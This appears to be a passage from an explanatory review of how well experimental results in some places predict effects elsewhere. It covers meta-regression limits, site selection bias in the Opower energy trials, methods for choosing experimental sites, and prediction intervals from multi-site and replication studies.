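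Many published analyses include more covariates than either standard supports. Geissbühler and colleagues examined 81 meta-regressions from 2002 and 2012, with a median of 23 studies, and found that 17% had fewer than five studies per covariate. In reviews of diagnostic tests, *Investigations of Heterogeneity in Diagnostic Test Accuracy Meta-Analysis* (2026) found that meta-regressions examined a median of 7.5 variables with a median of 11 studies. If an analyst put seven covariates in one model, the covariates would have to explain 78% of the variance to predict better than the average effect does. If they instead tested seven irrelevant and unrelated covariates one at a time, there would be a 30% chance that at least one seemed significant.

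Including interactions between covariates quickly raises the number of contexts needed. Igelmann and colleagues point out that a model with six covariates and all their pairwise interactions has 22 parameters, including the intercept. At ten studies per parameter, it would need 220 studies. By the break-even formula, its 21 coefficients must explain 40% of the variance with 54 contexts and 15% with 142. But leaving interactions out can also mislead. Igelmann and colleagues mention a reanalysis of one medical review, which found that an apparent trend over time might reflect an interaction between time and the patients' average age.

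### Differences that appear within a trial

Learning how effects vary with individual covariates takes far fewer contexts, because these covariates vary among the people in each trial. In Ashby, for example, the training adds \$600 more for people who had not worked in the past year than for those who had. Researchers can estimate this difference from a single trial by comparing the effects in the two groups. If the groups are equally large, the standard error of the difference is $4\sigma/\sqrt{n}$, twice that of the average effect. When $\sigma$ is \$5,000, the standard error is \$632 for one trial of 1,000 people. If the difference is the same in every town, it falls to \$200 with ten such trials, and adding the same number of people to the first trial would reduce it just as much.

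Suppose the analyst had only the average effect and the share of participants who had worked recently in each of the ten towns. If that share has a standard deviation of ten percentage points across towns, and the true effects have a further spread of \$200 for other reasons, the standard error for the same difference is about \$1,200. The analyst would need around 36 times as many towns to match the precision of the individual data.

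Relying on trial averages can also be misleading. Deeks and colleagues describe a set of trials with participants aged 18 to 60, where the treatment works much better at some ages than at others. If the average age is similar in every trial, a meta-regression on average age will not detect this. The relationship across trials can even be the opposite of the relationship within them. This problem, known as ecological bias, could have affected 65% of the meta-regressions that Geissbühler and colleagues examined.

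Brantner, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *Precision Mental Health*, use individual data from four trials that compared the antidepressants duloxetine and vortioxetine. They estimate within each trial how the difference between the drugs depends on a patient's characteristics, using a regression with interactions or a more flexible method such as BART. They then combine the four estimates for each type of patient and compute a prediction interval for similar patients in a new health system. They find no strong evidence that the better drug depends on any patient characteristic, except possibly age.

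Four trials can support this first step because each contains many patients. But the prediction interval also depends on how much the estimates vary between trials, and four trials provide only four observations of that variation. The number of contexts also matters if an individual-level covariate influences the effect differently in different places. Dehejia and colleagues found this in the census data, where the influence of a mother's age on the effect depended on the country.

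Individual data also can't show how national income or local unemployment changes an effect. When Dehejia and colleagues predicted each census from all the others, individual and context covariates both reduced the errors for fertility, but context covariates reduced them much more. They used six context covariates, including income, women's employment and the origin of the legal system. With well over a hundred contexts, these six needed to explain only about 5% of the variance, compared with a third if there had been twenty contexts.

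### Why would modelling matter most when data are sparse?

The break-even formula implies that sparse data can rarely support a model, which seems to contradict Dehejia and colleagues' conclusion that modelling matters most when data are sparse.

One possible explanation is that the census covariates are unusually informative. When Dehejia and colleagues regress prediction errors on the differences between pairs of contexts, the fertility rate alone gives an $R^2$ of 0.64, and all the covariates together give 0.72. If the covariates explained that much of the variance in effects, a model with only the fertility rate would need four contexts to beat the pooled average, and the full model, which has ten coefficients, would need sixteen.

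But these $R^2$ values probably don't describe the treatment effect. In the matching regression for mothers' work, a difference of 17 percentage points in women's employment changes the prediction error by 0.15. Yet all the measured effects on work lie between −0.023 and 0.025, so using one to predict another should never give an error much above 0.05. A change of 0.15 is about what we would expect if the regression predicted how many mothers work, not how much the treatment changes that number. The paper doesn't say it does this, but the published effects are hard to reconcile with any other reading. The correlation with income is a safer guide, and it suggests that the covariates are much weaker predictors.

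A better explanation may be that the study uses its error model only to pick an earlier census to copy. The model therefore only has to rank the earlier censuses roughly in the right order, and even badly estimated coefficients may be good enough for that.

We can test this idea by supposing that the model always copies the effect from a census with exactly the same covariates as the target. The copied effect still includes its own context's unexplained part and sampling noise, so the expected squared error is $2(1-R^2)v^2$. An ordinary regression with ten coefficients has a larger error with up to 22 contexts and a smaller one with 23 or more. With five coefficients, the regression becomes better at 13 contexts. Copying can therefore be a better way to use covariates when there are few contexts, which supports the explanation.

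But copying beats the pooled average only if $2(1-R^2)$ is less than $1+1/K$, so the covariates must explain about half the variance. This requirement hardly changes as contexts accumulate, and real matches are never perfect. The census test also gives little reason to prefer copying when data are sparse, since the plain average's yearly errors stayed within a much narrower range in the early years.

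The conclusion makes more sense as a comparison between ways of choosing which census to copy the effect from, since both of the study's geographical rules also use the effect from a single census. When there are few censuses to choose from, the nearest country may be very different from the target, so taking other covariates into account helps. The choice of method matters less once there are many censuses, because the nearest country is then usually similar to the target. Dehejia and colleagues give much the same reason for the improvement in the geographical rules, but applying it to their conclusion about modelling is an inference.

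They could check it by running the lasso model they built for their decision rule through the accumulation test, alongside the error model and the plain average. The break-even formula predicts that the average would do best at first and that the lasso model would overtake it as censuses accumulated.

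## Why the choice of contexts matters as much as their number

The break-even formula assumes that the target comes from the same population as the reference contexts. If it doesn't, the prediction error also depends on how much the target differs from those contexts, and more experiments in contexts like them may do little to reduce that error.

### Prediction error and distance

Dehejia and colleagues measure this dependence with an external validity function. It gives the expected prediction error for any difference $d$ in context covariates between the target and a reference sample:

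$$e(d) = E\big[\,\hat\tau_{\text{predicted}} - \hat\tau_{\text{target}} \;\big|\; V_{\text{target}} - V_{\text{reference}} = d\,\big].$$

$\hat\tau_{\text{predicted}}$ is the effect predicted from the reference sample after adjusting for individual covariates, and $\hat\tau_{\text{target}}$ is the effect measured in the target. If $e(0)$ is zero, a reference sample with the same context covariates as the target predicts the target effect correctly on average. The slope is the error that each unit of difference adds.

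In the census data, the expected error for fertility is close to zero when the contexts match. This is weak evidence, because the errors in the two directions nearly cancel. For most single covariates, a difference of one standard deviation adds between 0.05 and 0.1 to the error, while the average effect is only 0.04. The increase is 0.083 for income per person, 0.069 for mothers' education and 0.066 for women's employment. Geographical distance makes no clear difference below about 10,000 kilometres.

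As with mothers' work, the regression seems to predict the outcome itself, here how many women have more than two children, rather than the treatment effect. The slope and $R^2$ for mothers' education imply prediction errors with a standard deviation of about 0.27, but the published effects on fertility differ by at most 0.162.

The published effects allow a rough correction. Their spread of 0.025 and their correlation of 0.39 with log income imply that the effect changes by about 0.01 for each standard deviation of log income. A one-standard-deviation difference in log income between reference and target therefore adds an expected error of about a quarter of the average effect. This is much less than the study reports, but still enough to matter when the target is very different from the reference.

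### Features of people and features of places

When Dehejia and colleagues predicted each census from the others, context covariates reduced the errors for fertility much more than individual covariates did. They made each prediction with two regressions, one for women whose first two children were the same sex and one for the rest.

The contrast is even sharper for mothers' work, where individual covariates don't help at all but context covariates seem to help a great deal. Pritchett and Sandefur had argued from about a dozen studies that features of an economy or its institutions often matter more than those of individuals. The census study could test this with far more contexts.

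The result for work is doubtful, however. Judging by Cochran's Q, sampling noise accounts for more than half of the variation in those effects, so even perfect covariates could reduce the typical error by only about a quarter. A dramatic improvement therefore suggests that these predictions, too, partly reflect how many women work. The comparison also favors the context covariates, because the censuses record little about each woman beyond her age, education and marriage, while some context covariates, such as women's employment, are closely related to the outcomes. Better individual data might narrow the gap.

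Still, the fertility result suggests that adjusting only for participants' age and schooling may not be enough. Most methods for predicting effects in new places were developed with only a handful of sites, so researchers could not check what such an adjustment leaves out.

### Fifty similar countries or ten different ones?

Suppose the effect on fertility rises by 0.01 for each standard deviation of log income, and other features and sampling noise add a spread of 0.023. Both figures are close to those in the census data. One analyst has fifty samples from fairly rich countries, whose log incomes cluster around one standard deviation above the world average, with a spread of 0.2 standard deviations. Another has ten samples spaced evenly from two standard deviations below the average to two above.

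Each analyst can use the pooled average or fit a straight line through the effects. For a target with income $x_0$, the variance of the line's prediction error is

$$r^2\left[1 + \frac{1}{K} + \frac{(x_0-\bar x)^2}{\sum_k (x_k-\bar x)^2}\right],$$

where $r$ is 0.023, $x_k$ is income in reference context $k$, and $\bar x$ is the average income of the reference contexts. The last term is large when the target is far from that average or the reference contexts are close together. The table gives the typical error for three targets.

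| Target's income, in standard deviations from the world average | Fifty similar countries, average | Fifty similar countries, line | Ten varied countries, average | Ten varied countries, line |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (like the fifty) | 0.023 | 0.023 | 0.026 | 0.025 |
| −2 (as poor as the poorest of the ten) | 0.038 | 0.054 | 0.031 | 0.027 |
| −3 (poorer than all of them) | 0.046 | 0.069 | 0.038 | 0.030 |

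The fifty samples from rich countries predict slightly better than the ten varied samples when the target is a similar country, but much worse when it is poor. For a poor target, an analyst with the fifty samples would do better to use their average than to fit a line. The fifty countries have such similar incomes that the estimated slope is very imprecise, and the prediction multiplies any error in the slope by the distance to the target. At an income of −2, the analyst would need about 650 similar samples to predict as well as the line through the ten varied countries.

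Even if income turns out not to matter, the pooled average has a typical error only about 0.001 higher with the smaller base of ten samples than with fifty.

The bottom row depends heavily on the assumption of a straight line. If the effect stopped falling once income dropped below a certain level, neither analyst would have data to show it, and the true error could be well above 0.030. Ten samples also can't be well spread over many covariates at once, so the analyst has to decide which differences to cover.

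### The first ten energy trials

Researchers can usually run experiments only with partners who agree to take part, and these partners may differ from the other possible targets in ways that change the effect. In *Site Selection Bias in Program Evaluation*, Allcott (2015) studies this problem with an unusually large set of trials.

The treatment is a letter from the company Opower that compares a household's electricity use with that of its neighbours and suggests ways to save. By February 2013, 58 American utilities had tested it in 111 randomised trials with 8.6 million households. The letters were nearly the same everywhere, so differences between them are unlikely to explain much of the variation in results.

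Allcott used data on about 508,000 households in the first ten sites to predict the average effect in the next 101. The letters reduced electricity use by about 1.7% in the first ten sites but by only 1.26% in the later ones. Reweighting the early households to resemble the later ones gave a prediction 0.41 percentage points too high, and a regression on household characteristics gave one 0.66 points too high. In a nationwide programme, errors of this size would overstate the first year's savings by \$560 million to \$920 million.

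The regression did worse because of electric heating. Electrically heated homes saved more in the early sites and were three times as common in the later ones, so the regression predicted a larger effect in the later sites, but the actual effect there was smaller than in the early ones. Across individual sites, the regression's predictions were uncorrelated with the measured effects.

Ten randomly chosen sites would probably have predicted the average effect at the other sites much better than the first ten did. The effects have a standard deviation of 0.45 points across the 111 sites, so the average of ten random sites would typically differ from the average of the other 101 by about 0.15 points. A single random site would typically be off by about 0.45 points, only slightly more than the first ten sites were after reweighting.

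Allcott finds several reasons why the early sites differed:

- Utilities often started with their heaviest users, who respond more to the letters. When a utility added another group of households, the effect was on average 0.09 points smaller than in its previous group.
- Utilities in richer and more environmentalist areas were more likely to adopt the programme early, and their customers also saved more.
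- Investor-owned utilities mostly waited for evidence from others. Their customers saved less, perhaps because they were less engaged with the company.

Only the first of these involved choosing people expected to respond well. Opower had to approach 50 to 100 utilities to sign up its first ten, and neither side knew much about where the letters would work best. Evidence can therefore be badly skewed even if nobody is trying to make the programme look good.

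Site selection adds to the expected squared error of the pooled average. The amount it adds is the square of the difference between the mean effect in the places that get studied and the mean effect in the target population. Running more experiments does not reduce this amount if the same kinds of places keep volunteering. When the trials were added in the order they began, the running average stayed further from the final average than the average of a random sample of the same size would have been, until only the last 10 to 30 sites remained.

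Adjusting for features of the utilities helped only when there were about 25 or more sites. With fewer, the adjusted predictions were unreliable and could change a lot when a site was added. With more, they improved considerably but were still worse than predictions from randomly selected sites. The measured features explain just under a third of the decline in effects over time.

Even 111 trials, more than twice the fifty suggested by the census study, may give a biased prediction for the whole country. Multiplying their average effect by national spending on electricity gives first-year savings of \$1.80 billion. Adjusting for the features of all 882 potential partner utilities lowers the estimate to \$1.45 billion, and Allcott warns that unmeasured differences could bias that figure too.

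Medicine has similar problems. In the 1990s, two large trials of surgery on the carotid artery in the neck admitted only experienced surgeons and hospitals with low death rates. After the trials found the operation effective, it became almost twice as common, but death rates were significantly higher at hospitals outside the trials.

### Where to run the next experiment

If researchers can run only one experiment to predict the effect everywhere else, a typical context is a sensible choice. Dehejia and colleagues tested this by using each census in turn to predict all the others. The average error was lowest for censuses near the middle of the covariate distribution and rose steadily with distance from the rest. They used Mahalanobis distance, which puts covariates on a common scale and avoids counting the same difference twice when covariates are correlated. Researchers can compute it before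 running any experiment.

A context with typical covariates can still have an unusual effect. When Dehejia and colleagues weighted the covariates by how well they predict the effect, the United States in 1980 was the most central census, but its effect was 0.061, about 0.02 above the average. Using it to predict the effect in every other census would give a typical error of about 0.033, compared with 0.025 for a census with an average effect.

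Once some experiments have been run, the best context for the next one depends on where evidence is missing. To learn how effects vary, Dehejia and colleagues recommend choosing the contexts least like those already studied, because existing evidence is least reliable there. In the example of rich and poor countries, the fifty-first experiment should be in a poor one.

*Selecting Experimental Sites for External Validity* turns the choice into a formal problem. The programme teaches migrant workers in South Asia to send money home by phone. A site is a migration corridor, meaning the district where migrants work and the district where their families live. The method has four steps:

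1. Assign a joint probability distribution to the effects in all the corridors. If two corridors are expected to have similar effects, a result from one also changes the prediction for the other.
2. For each possible set of experimental sites, simulate the results that the experiments might produce.
3. After each simulated result, update the predictions and adopt the programme wherever its expected benefit exceeds its cost.
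4. Choose the set of sites that leads to the highest average welfare.

An experiment is useful in this framework only if it could change a decision somewhere. If the programme is almost certain to be worthwhile in a corridor, learning more about it has little value. The selected sites therefore tend to be typical of the places where the decision is still uncertain. In Bangladesh, the best pair of sites yields more than seven times the expected welfare of the worst pair. The difference is only 8% in Pakistan and 6% in India, because many decisions there are already fairly clear. Among the uncertain corridors in those two countries, the difference is 41% and 33% respectively.

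The same method shows when to stop adding sites. The researchers had funding for two sites per country with 2,000 households each. Each extra site has fixed costs, so the budget covers fewer households. In the simulations for Bangladesh, most of the benefit comes from the first site, and welfare starts to fall at five or six sites. In those for Pakistan, it starts to fall at three. So spreading participants over as many sites as possible is not always best, even when effects vary widely.

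These results come from the same assumed distribution that the method uses to choose the sites, so the chosen sites are the best by construction. Random selection does poorly in the simulations, but part of the loss must come from the crude rule it is paired with, which adopts the programme either everywhere or nowhere. A more general concern is that one or two randomly selected sites can easily be unusual.

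Other methods require less prior knowledge. The one in *Externally Valid Selection of Experimental Sites via the k-Median Problem* (Montiel Olea, Prallon and colleagues, 2024) requires only a limit on how much the effects in any two sites could differ. It chooses the $k$ sites that minimize the sum of these limits between each target and its nearest experiment. Suppose five towns have unemployment rates of 4%, 5%, 6%, 12% and 13%, and the limit is proportional to the difference in rates. With one experiment, the best choice is the town with 6%. With two, it is the town with 5% and the town with either 12% or 13%, which puts every town within one percentage point of an experiment.

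Each target's prediction then comes from the nearest experiment alone. Montiel Olea and colleagues show that, under their conditions, this minimises the worst-case welfare loss if effects may vary a lot. Averaging several experiments would reduce noise but also bring in results from less similar places. Egami and Lee's synthetic purposive sampling instead chooses sites whose weighted averages resemble the places left out.

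All these methods treat the list of targets as known. In *Experimental Site Selection Under Directional Distribution Shifts*, Bouyamourn (2025) instead assumes that the eventual targets will differ from the candidate sites in a direction the researcher can name. For example, a class-size experiment might draw on schools that are richer than those where the policy will apply. The method chooses the sites that limit the worst error across a range of possible shifts in that direction. In simulations based on a school experiment in Tennessee and a microcredit trial in Morocco, it had lower average error than existing methods, but the simulations included exactly the shift it was designed for. Opower's researchers could have used it to prepare for less environmentalist customers, but only if they had anticipated that difference.

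A sophisticated method of choosing sites can also do worse than choosing them at random. *AExGym* (2024), a set of benchmark problems for experimental design, includes a test based on the microcredit trials that Meager analysed. The task is to choose sites and then guess whether the effect is positive or negative in the others. A D-optimal design, which chooses sites to estimate the coefficients of a regression as precisely as possible, did worse than random selection and stopped improving as it added sites. This is only one test on a small collection of trials, but it fits a general problem with such designs, which is that they rely on the regression having the right form and the right covariates. In the example with ten countries, putting five at each end of the income range would reduce the line's error for the poor target from 0.027 to 0.025, but the analyst could no longer tell whether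 the relationship is a straight line.

With more than a few sites, a reasonable compromise is to divide the candidates into groups by the covariates expected to matter, then choose at random within each group. The groups ensure variety, and the random choice protects against selection on features that nobody measured. This only works if the chosen sites agree to take part. Researchers evaluating American job-training programmes in the 1980s planned to choose sites this way, but only 16 of the 200 they approached agreed.

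### Can any number of trials support a local prediction?

Some philosophers doubt that better sampling would solve the problem. Joyce and Cartwright, in *Bridging the Gap Between Research and Practice*, argue that a trial shows that a programme worked for the people who took part, while a school needs to know whether it will work for its own pupils. Inferring the second from a count of successful trials is induction by simple enumeration, a weak form of inference. However many white swans someone sees in Regent's Park, they can't conclude that all swans are white. Physicists can measure the charge of one electron and generalise to all of them because they have strong theoretical and experimental reasons to think that electrons are alike in this respect. A school likewise needs reasons to expect its pupils to respond as the participants did, and more trials are no substitute for those reasons.

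Joyce and Cartwright list three kinds of knowledge needed for a local prediction. The first is whether local conditions allow the programme to produce its effect. Paying parents to vaccinate their children will achieve little if there is no clinic within reach. The second is whether the necessary support factors are present. Educational software, for example, requires computers and the skills to use them. The third is what might derail the programme. A programme that relies on group homework may fail where pupils live far apart.

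Statisticians can reply that random sampling provides a reason for expecting similarity, even when nobody knows the mechanism. Suppose researchers measure the effect in $K$ contexts chosen at random from a population, and the target is another random draw from it. Before anyone sees the results, each of the $K+1$ contexts is equally likely to have the largest or the smallest measured effect. The target's effect therefore lies within the range of the others with probability

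$$1 - \frac{2}{K+1}.$$

If contexts are sampled at random, the chance that the result in a new context falls within the range of earlier results is 82% with ten contexts, 95% with 39 and 96% with fifty. The calculation assumes that the experiments are similarly precise, but it doesn't require a theory of why effects differ or a normal distribution. Under random sampling, the number of trials therefore supports a prediction, although the range may be too wide to be useful.

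The energy trials show how much the choice of sites can affect predictions. The smallest effect in the first eleven sites was 1.34%. If those sites had been a random sample, only about 8% of later sites should have had a smaller effect, but 67 of the next 100 did. Joyce and Cartwright accept that random sampling can justify generalising, but point out that education researchers rarely manage it and that conditions may change afterwards.

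A second reply is that context covariates can stand in for mechanisms that nobody understands. If the effect has risen with income in many varied countries, an analyst can use that pattern without knowing its cause and can check it on left-out contexts. But this check can't show how the effect depends on a feature that is the same in every reference context. Suppose Ashby, Borley and Carrow all have buses to the main employers and Denholm has none. Fifty more trials in towns with buses would not show the council what happens without them, whereas someone who understands how the training leads to jobs would spot the problem immediately.

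The council could then make a change that it would not get from any prediction model, such as adding a bus service to the programme. Joyce and Cartwright think it is more useful for schools to ask what must be in place for a programme to work than to ask whether an average effect will carry over.

Knowledge of mechanisms can be wrong too, so it makes sense to test it like any other basis for prediction. The South Asian study shows how to combine it with statistical evidence. Its researchers built a model of how migrants decide what to send home and used it to predict effects in corridors without experiments. In the model, mobile money is more valuable when families live far away and less convenient where few agents pay out cash. Because the model might be wrong, the researchers gave it only half the weight when deciding how closely the effects in different corridors should be related. They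 gave the other half to the simpler assumption that corridors with similar incomes and distances have similar effects.

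## What other multi-site experiments show

The figure of fifty samples comes from one natural experiment, and it would be more convincing if predictions for other treatments also became reliable at about that number. Several teams have used experiments in some contexts to predict the results in others, with between one and 150 reference contexts.

### Good predictions where effects barely vary

Olsen, Orr and colleagues (2023), in *Using a Multi-Site RCT to Predict Impacts for a Single Site*, tested how well six multi-site trials of education and youth programmes could predict a programme's effect at a single site. They predicted the effect at each site from the other sites in the same trial, using the average effect at those sites, the lasso or BART. The lasso and BART could use covariates describing the students, the schools, the programme as each site delivered it, and what the control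 group received instead.

Olsen and colleagues measured error as the root mean squared prediction error, the "typical error" of the earlier examples. A single school has few pupils, so its estimated effect is noisy, which would make any prediction look bad. They therefore combined the errors from all sites in a meta-analysis, which separates sampling noise from real prediction error.

All three methods were accurate in the trials of gang violence prevention and student mentoring. Effects in these trials hardly varied between sites, so the average effect was a good prediction for each site and there was almost no variation for the covariates to explain. In the trials of charter schools and of two teacher preparation programmes, effects varied substantially and no method was accurate. BART usually had the smallest errors when it could use all four kinds of covariates, but its errors were still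 above 0.04 standard deviations.

That benchmark is the average effect of education programmes on broad achievement tests, according to a recent synthesis. An error of this size can lead someone to mistake an average programme for one with no effect, or the reverse. Adding sites would not have fixed this for the simplest method, which predicts with the pooled average, because its error can't fall below the spread of true effects across sites.

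Vivalt (2020), *How Much Can We Generalize From Impact Evaluations?*, covers a much wider range of programmes, with 635 evaluations of 20 kinds of development programme, from deworming to microfinance. Vivalt fitted a random-effects model to each combination of programme and outcome, such as cash transfers and school enrolment, and used the estimated mean and spread of effects to calculate how often a prediction for another study would have the right sign.

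Collins summarises the published results in *Generalisability*. For the median combination, a prediction based on a similar study has the right sign 61% of the time, compared with 50% for a coin toss. A naive prediction of the effect's size is likely to be wrong by about 249%.

Vivalt's 2019 presentation of the same work reports slightly better accuracy, with the right sign predicted 67% of the time and a typical error of 2.15 times the mean effect. It also reports that predictions have the right sign at least 90% of the time for the effects of bed nets on malaria, conditional cash transfers on school enrolment, and text-message reminders on attendance, but do only slightly better than chance for most outcomes of microfinance and financial literacy training.

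These percentages depend on the fitted model's assumption that true effects are normally distributed. A more direct clue about thresholds in the presentation is that, across 47 combinations of programme and outcome, the number of studies had no clear relationship with how much true effects varied. We would expect this if the variation is intrinsic.

### Do covariates help?

Where effects vary a lot, a heterogeneity model could explain some of the variation, but there are often too few contexts to fit it well. *Effects of VR interventions on pediatric ADHD* combines 45 effects from 11 studies of virtual-reality programmes for children with attention deficit hyperactivity disorder. It compares the average with two ridge regressions, which shrink every coefficient towards zero. The typical error in predicting effects left out of the fit was 1.11 for the average, 1.16 for the regression on sample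 and context features, and 1.15 for the regression on all the covariates.

Even with shrinkage, the regressions predicted less accurately than the average did, probably because the right amount of shrinkage is hard to estimate from so little data. Effects from the same study share a context, as repeated censuses of one country do, so the 45 effects provide much less information than 45 independent effects would.

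The lasso also did poorly in the school trials. In one comparison, a lasso using only features of the programme did worse than the plain average in 994 of 1,000 resamples of the data.

Vivalt tried a less demanding approach, choosing the single covariate that best fitted the results for each combination of intervention and outcome. The best covariate reduced the spread of true effects by only about a tenth for conditional cash transfers and enrolment (36 studies), and by 43% for deworming and children's weight (nine studies). In two of the ten combinations in the presentation, the estimated spread rose slightly.

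Choosing a covariate after seeing the results makes it look more useful than it is. If an analyst has ten studies and tries ten covariates that are unrelated to the treatment effect and to each other, the best of them will typically have an $R^2$ of about 0.36. In seven of Vivalt's ten combinations, the chosen covariate has an $R^2$ between 0.32 and 0.43, based on 8 to 13 studies, and chance could explain much of that.

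Vivalt has much stronger evidence on whether it matters who runs a programme, because all 20 kinds of programme can contribute to the estimate. In a regression on 597 results, effects were about 0.06 standard deviations smaller when a government ran the programme than when academics or a non-governmental organisation did. So a government that plans to take over a charity's successful pilot should probably expect a smaller effect. Pooling different treatments is one of the few ways to get hundreds of observations for a feature of the context, but it assumes that the feature matters in roughly the same way for deworming as for microfinance.

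Published studies can also differ from the target in ways that no covariate measures. Collins describes how DellaVigna and Linos compared trials of nudges, which are small changes to how people are offered a choice. Nudges raised take-up by an average of 8.7 percentage points in trials from academic journals, but by only 1.4 points in 126 trials run by two American "nudge units". DellaVigna and Linos attribute about 70% of the gap to selective publication, made worse by small trials. An analyst who used the journal average to predict the units' results would have expected an effect about six times the actual average.

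### Predicting how wrong a prediction could be

*Assessing Methods for Generalizing Experimental Impact Estimates to Target Populations* (Kern, Stuart and colleagues, 2016) examined methods for applying the results of a specific experiment to other populations. According to Jin and colleagues, it found that adjusting for covariates gave predictions that were right on average across several sites. That meets the standard of zero average error, but not necessarily stricter standards.

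Jin and colleagues tested the coverage of prediction intervals. They used data from Many Labs 1 and the Pipeline project, in which laboratories repeated the same psychology experiments as exactly as they could. Together these projects provide 680 studies of 25 hypotheses at 65 sites. For every pair of sites that had tested the same hypothesis, Jin and colleagues predicted the result at one from the result at the other, adjusting for individual covariates such as age, gender, education, income and political ideology.

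If these covariates accounted for all real differences between sites, 95% intervals would contain about 95% of the target results, but they contained fewer. For some hypotheses, the adjusted intervals did worse than intervals that ignored all differences between sites, because they understated the uncertainty that remained after adjustment. Jin and colleagues also cite an analysis of welfare-to-work experiments in which differences in covariates explained less than 10% of the discrepancies between sites.

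The recorded differences were still useful, because they helped to show how large the unrecorded ones might be. Jin and colleagues turn this into a prediction interval in five steps:

1. Adjust the effect in the reference sample to the covariates of the target. Call the result $\hat\tau_w$.
2. Measure how far apart the two groups are on the $L$ recorded covariates:

$$d_X = \sqrt{\frac{1}{L}\sum_{\ell=1}^{L}\frac{(\bar X_{\ell,\text{target}}-\bar X_{\ell,\text{reference}})^2}{\mathrm{Var}_{\text{reference}}(X_\ell)}}.$$

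3. Give each participant in the reference sample a score, constructed so that the average score is the treatment effect. If half the participants receive the treatment, the score is twice the outcome for treated people and minus twice the outcome for the others. Let $s$ be the standard deviation of the part of this score that the covariates do not predict.
4. Choose limits $r_L$ and $r_U$ for the shift due to everything unrecorded, as multiples of $d_X$.
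5. Report the interval from $\hat\tau_w + r_L\,d_X\,s$ to $\hat\tau_w + r_U\,d_X\,s$.

Suppose the outcome has a mean of zero and a standard deviation of 1, so $s$ is about 2. The two groups differ by 0.1 standard deviations in age and 0.2 in income, which gives $d_X = 0.16$. With limits of −1 and 1, the margin is about 0.32. If the adjusted effect is 0.50, the interval runs from 0.18 to 0.82.

Limits of −1 and 1 mean that, on this scale, the unrecorded shift is no larger than the recorded one. The reasoning is that many small accidents make participants differ between laboratories, and these accidents affect recorded and unrecorded features alike. If two groups differ only slightly in age, schooling and income, they probably also differ only slightly in unmeasured features.

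#### How much calibration data does the interval need?

With fixed limits, the method needs only one complete experiment and the target's covariates. In both projects, its intervals reached 95% coverage for most hypotheses and were much narrower than intervals based on a worst-case difference between sites.

Their good coverage is mainly an empirical finding. Jin and colleagues offer a mathematical model of random differences between sites to explain it. But with large samples and many covariates, that model guarantees only that the unrecorded shift falls within the fixed limits about 68% of the time. Coverage is higher if unrecorded features explain only a small part of the variation in people's scores.

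If researchers have results from several sites, they can estimate the limits instead. They calculate the ratio of the unrecorded to the recorded shift for each pair of sites, then use the range of the middle 95% of these ratios. The data can come from other hypotheses tested at the same sites or from other sites that tested the same hypothesis. In both projects, calibrating on other hypotheses gave coverage close to 95%, with intervals not much wider than those based on the true range of ratios.

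One hypothesis tested in all 29 Pipeline populations gives 812 ratios, counting each pair in both directions. These ratios are far from independent, since each population appears in 56 of them. As with randomly sampled contexts, 39 independent ratios are needed for their range to contain a new ratio 95% of the time. Although 39 is not far below fifty, the requirement is much easier to meet because the results can come from other treatments.

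#### Where the method stops working

Jin and colleagues limit their conclusions to projects like these two, where researchers try to copy one another and differences arise by accident. They give three situations in which the reasoning might fail:

- Researchers deliberately choose sites that differ from each other.
- Researchers control who takes part so that the recorded covariates match. In the extreme case, $d_X$ is zero and the interval shrinks to a point, however different the groups are in other ways.
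- Researchers change the treatment or the procedure between sites.

The test of the first situation used 13 panels of participants that another team had chosen for their diversity. Intervals with fixed limits still had valid coverage but were much wider than necessary, probably because that team had varied the recorded features more than the unrecorded ones. Calibrating the limits on some of the panels made the intervals for the others much narrower.

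The differences between towns that try a job-training programme are probably more like those between the deliberately chosen panels than those between laboratories following one protocol, and the towns' programmes may differ too. The method uses only individual covariates here, so a difference in local unemployment would affect the width of the interval only if it also showed up in the residents' recorded characteristics.

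In a post about a revision of a paper on development programmes, Vivalt reports a correlation of 0.54 between the average standard deviation within studies and the variance of true effects between them. The relationship is much noisier for individual studies, so one trial's data give only a rough idea of how much the effect might vary elsewhere.

### A case with 150 reference contexts

Some researchers avoid the shortage of contexts by creating their own. *Integrative Experiments Identify How Punishment Impacts Welfare in Public Goods Games* (Alsobay, Rand and colleagues, 2025) does this with a standard cooperation experiment. Each player receives coins and can put some into a common fund, which the experimenter multiplies and shares equally. The group earns most if everyone contributes, but each player earns more by keeping their coins. The treatment lets players pay to reduce another player's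 earnings.

The researchers varied 14 features of the game, including group size, the number of rounds and whether players could chat. Each combination of features is a context. In the first wave, they spread 320 experimental conditions evenly over the possible combinations and ran each one once. This produced 150 usable pairs of games that were identical except for the punishment option. The second wave tested 20 new, randomly chosen combinations, with 8 to 12 usable games for each condition. In total, 7,100 people took part.

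The effect of punishment varied widely. On a scale where 0 means nobody contributes and 1 means full cooperation, punishment lowered the result from 0.72 to 0.40 in one of the new combinations and raised it from 0.63 to 0.81 in another.

For each new combination, the models used the features of the game and the result without punishment to predict the group's earnings with punishment, as a percentage of what full cooperation would bring. The best model was an elastic net, a regression that, like the lasso, shrinks coefficients and can drop some of them. Its typical error was 4.5 percentage points, compared with about 6.6 for always predicting the first wave's mean result with punishment, which gives an out-of-sample $R^2$ of 0.53. An ordinary regression without interactions had an error of 5.2 points and an $R^2$ of 0.38.

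The elastic net included interactions between all pairs of features, about a hundred terms in total. By the break-even formula, an ordinary regression with that many terms and 150 contexts would have to explain roughly two thirds of the variance to predict better than the mean. Shrinkage made it possible to include the interactions, some of which seem to matter. For example, longer games made punishment more beneficial only when players could communicate.

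More flexible models did worse. The random forest had an error of 5.4 points, the neural network 5.8 and XGBoost, another method that combines many trees, 6.3. The neural network was also unstable. Its error rose to 8.5 points, well above the error from predicting the mean, when a stricter rule for excluding games left 136 pairs for training, while the elastic net's error hardly changed. So even 150 contexts were not enough to make a flexible model reliable.

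The $R^2$ of 0.53 calls for caution for two reasons. First, it compares the model with the mean result under punishment, whereas a pooled average, as defined here, would add the average effect to each game's own result without punishment. That rule might have had an error below 6.6, which would shrink the model's advantage. Second, the test has only 20 targets. The average expert forecast was about as accurate as the mean, and the 95% interval for the model's advantage over it runs from −0.1 to 3.7 points.

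#### How few contexts would have been enough?

In cross-validation on the first wave, the ordinary regression's typical error was 13.2 points, because each result came from a single game and was very noisy. That noise also makes the coefficients uncertain. Under the assumptions of the break-even formula, the published errors suggest that this uncertainty accounts for about 60% of the regression's squared error in the new combinations, and that with fewer than about eighty pairs the regression would probably have predicted worse than the mean.

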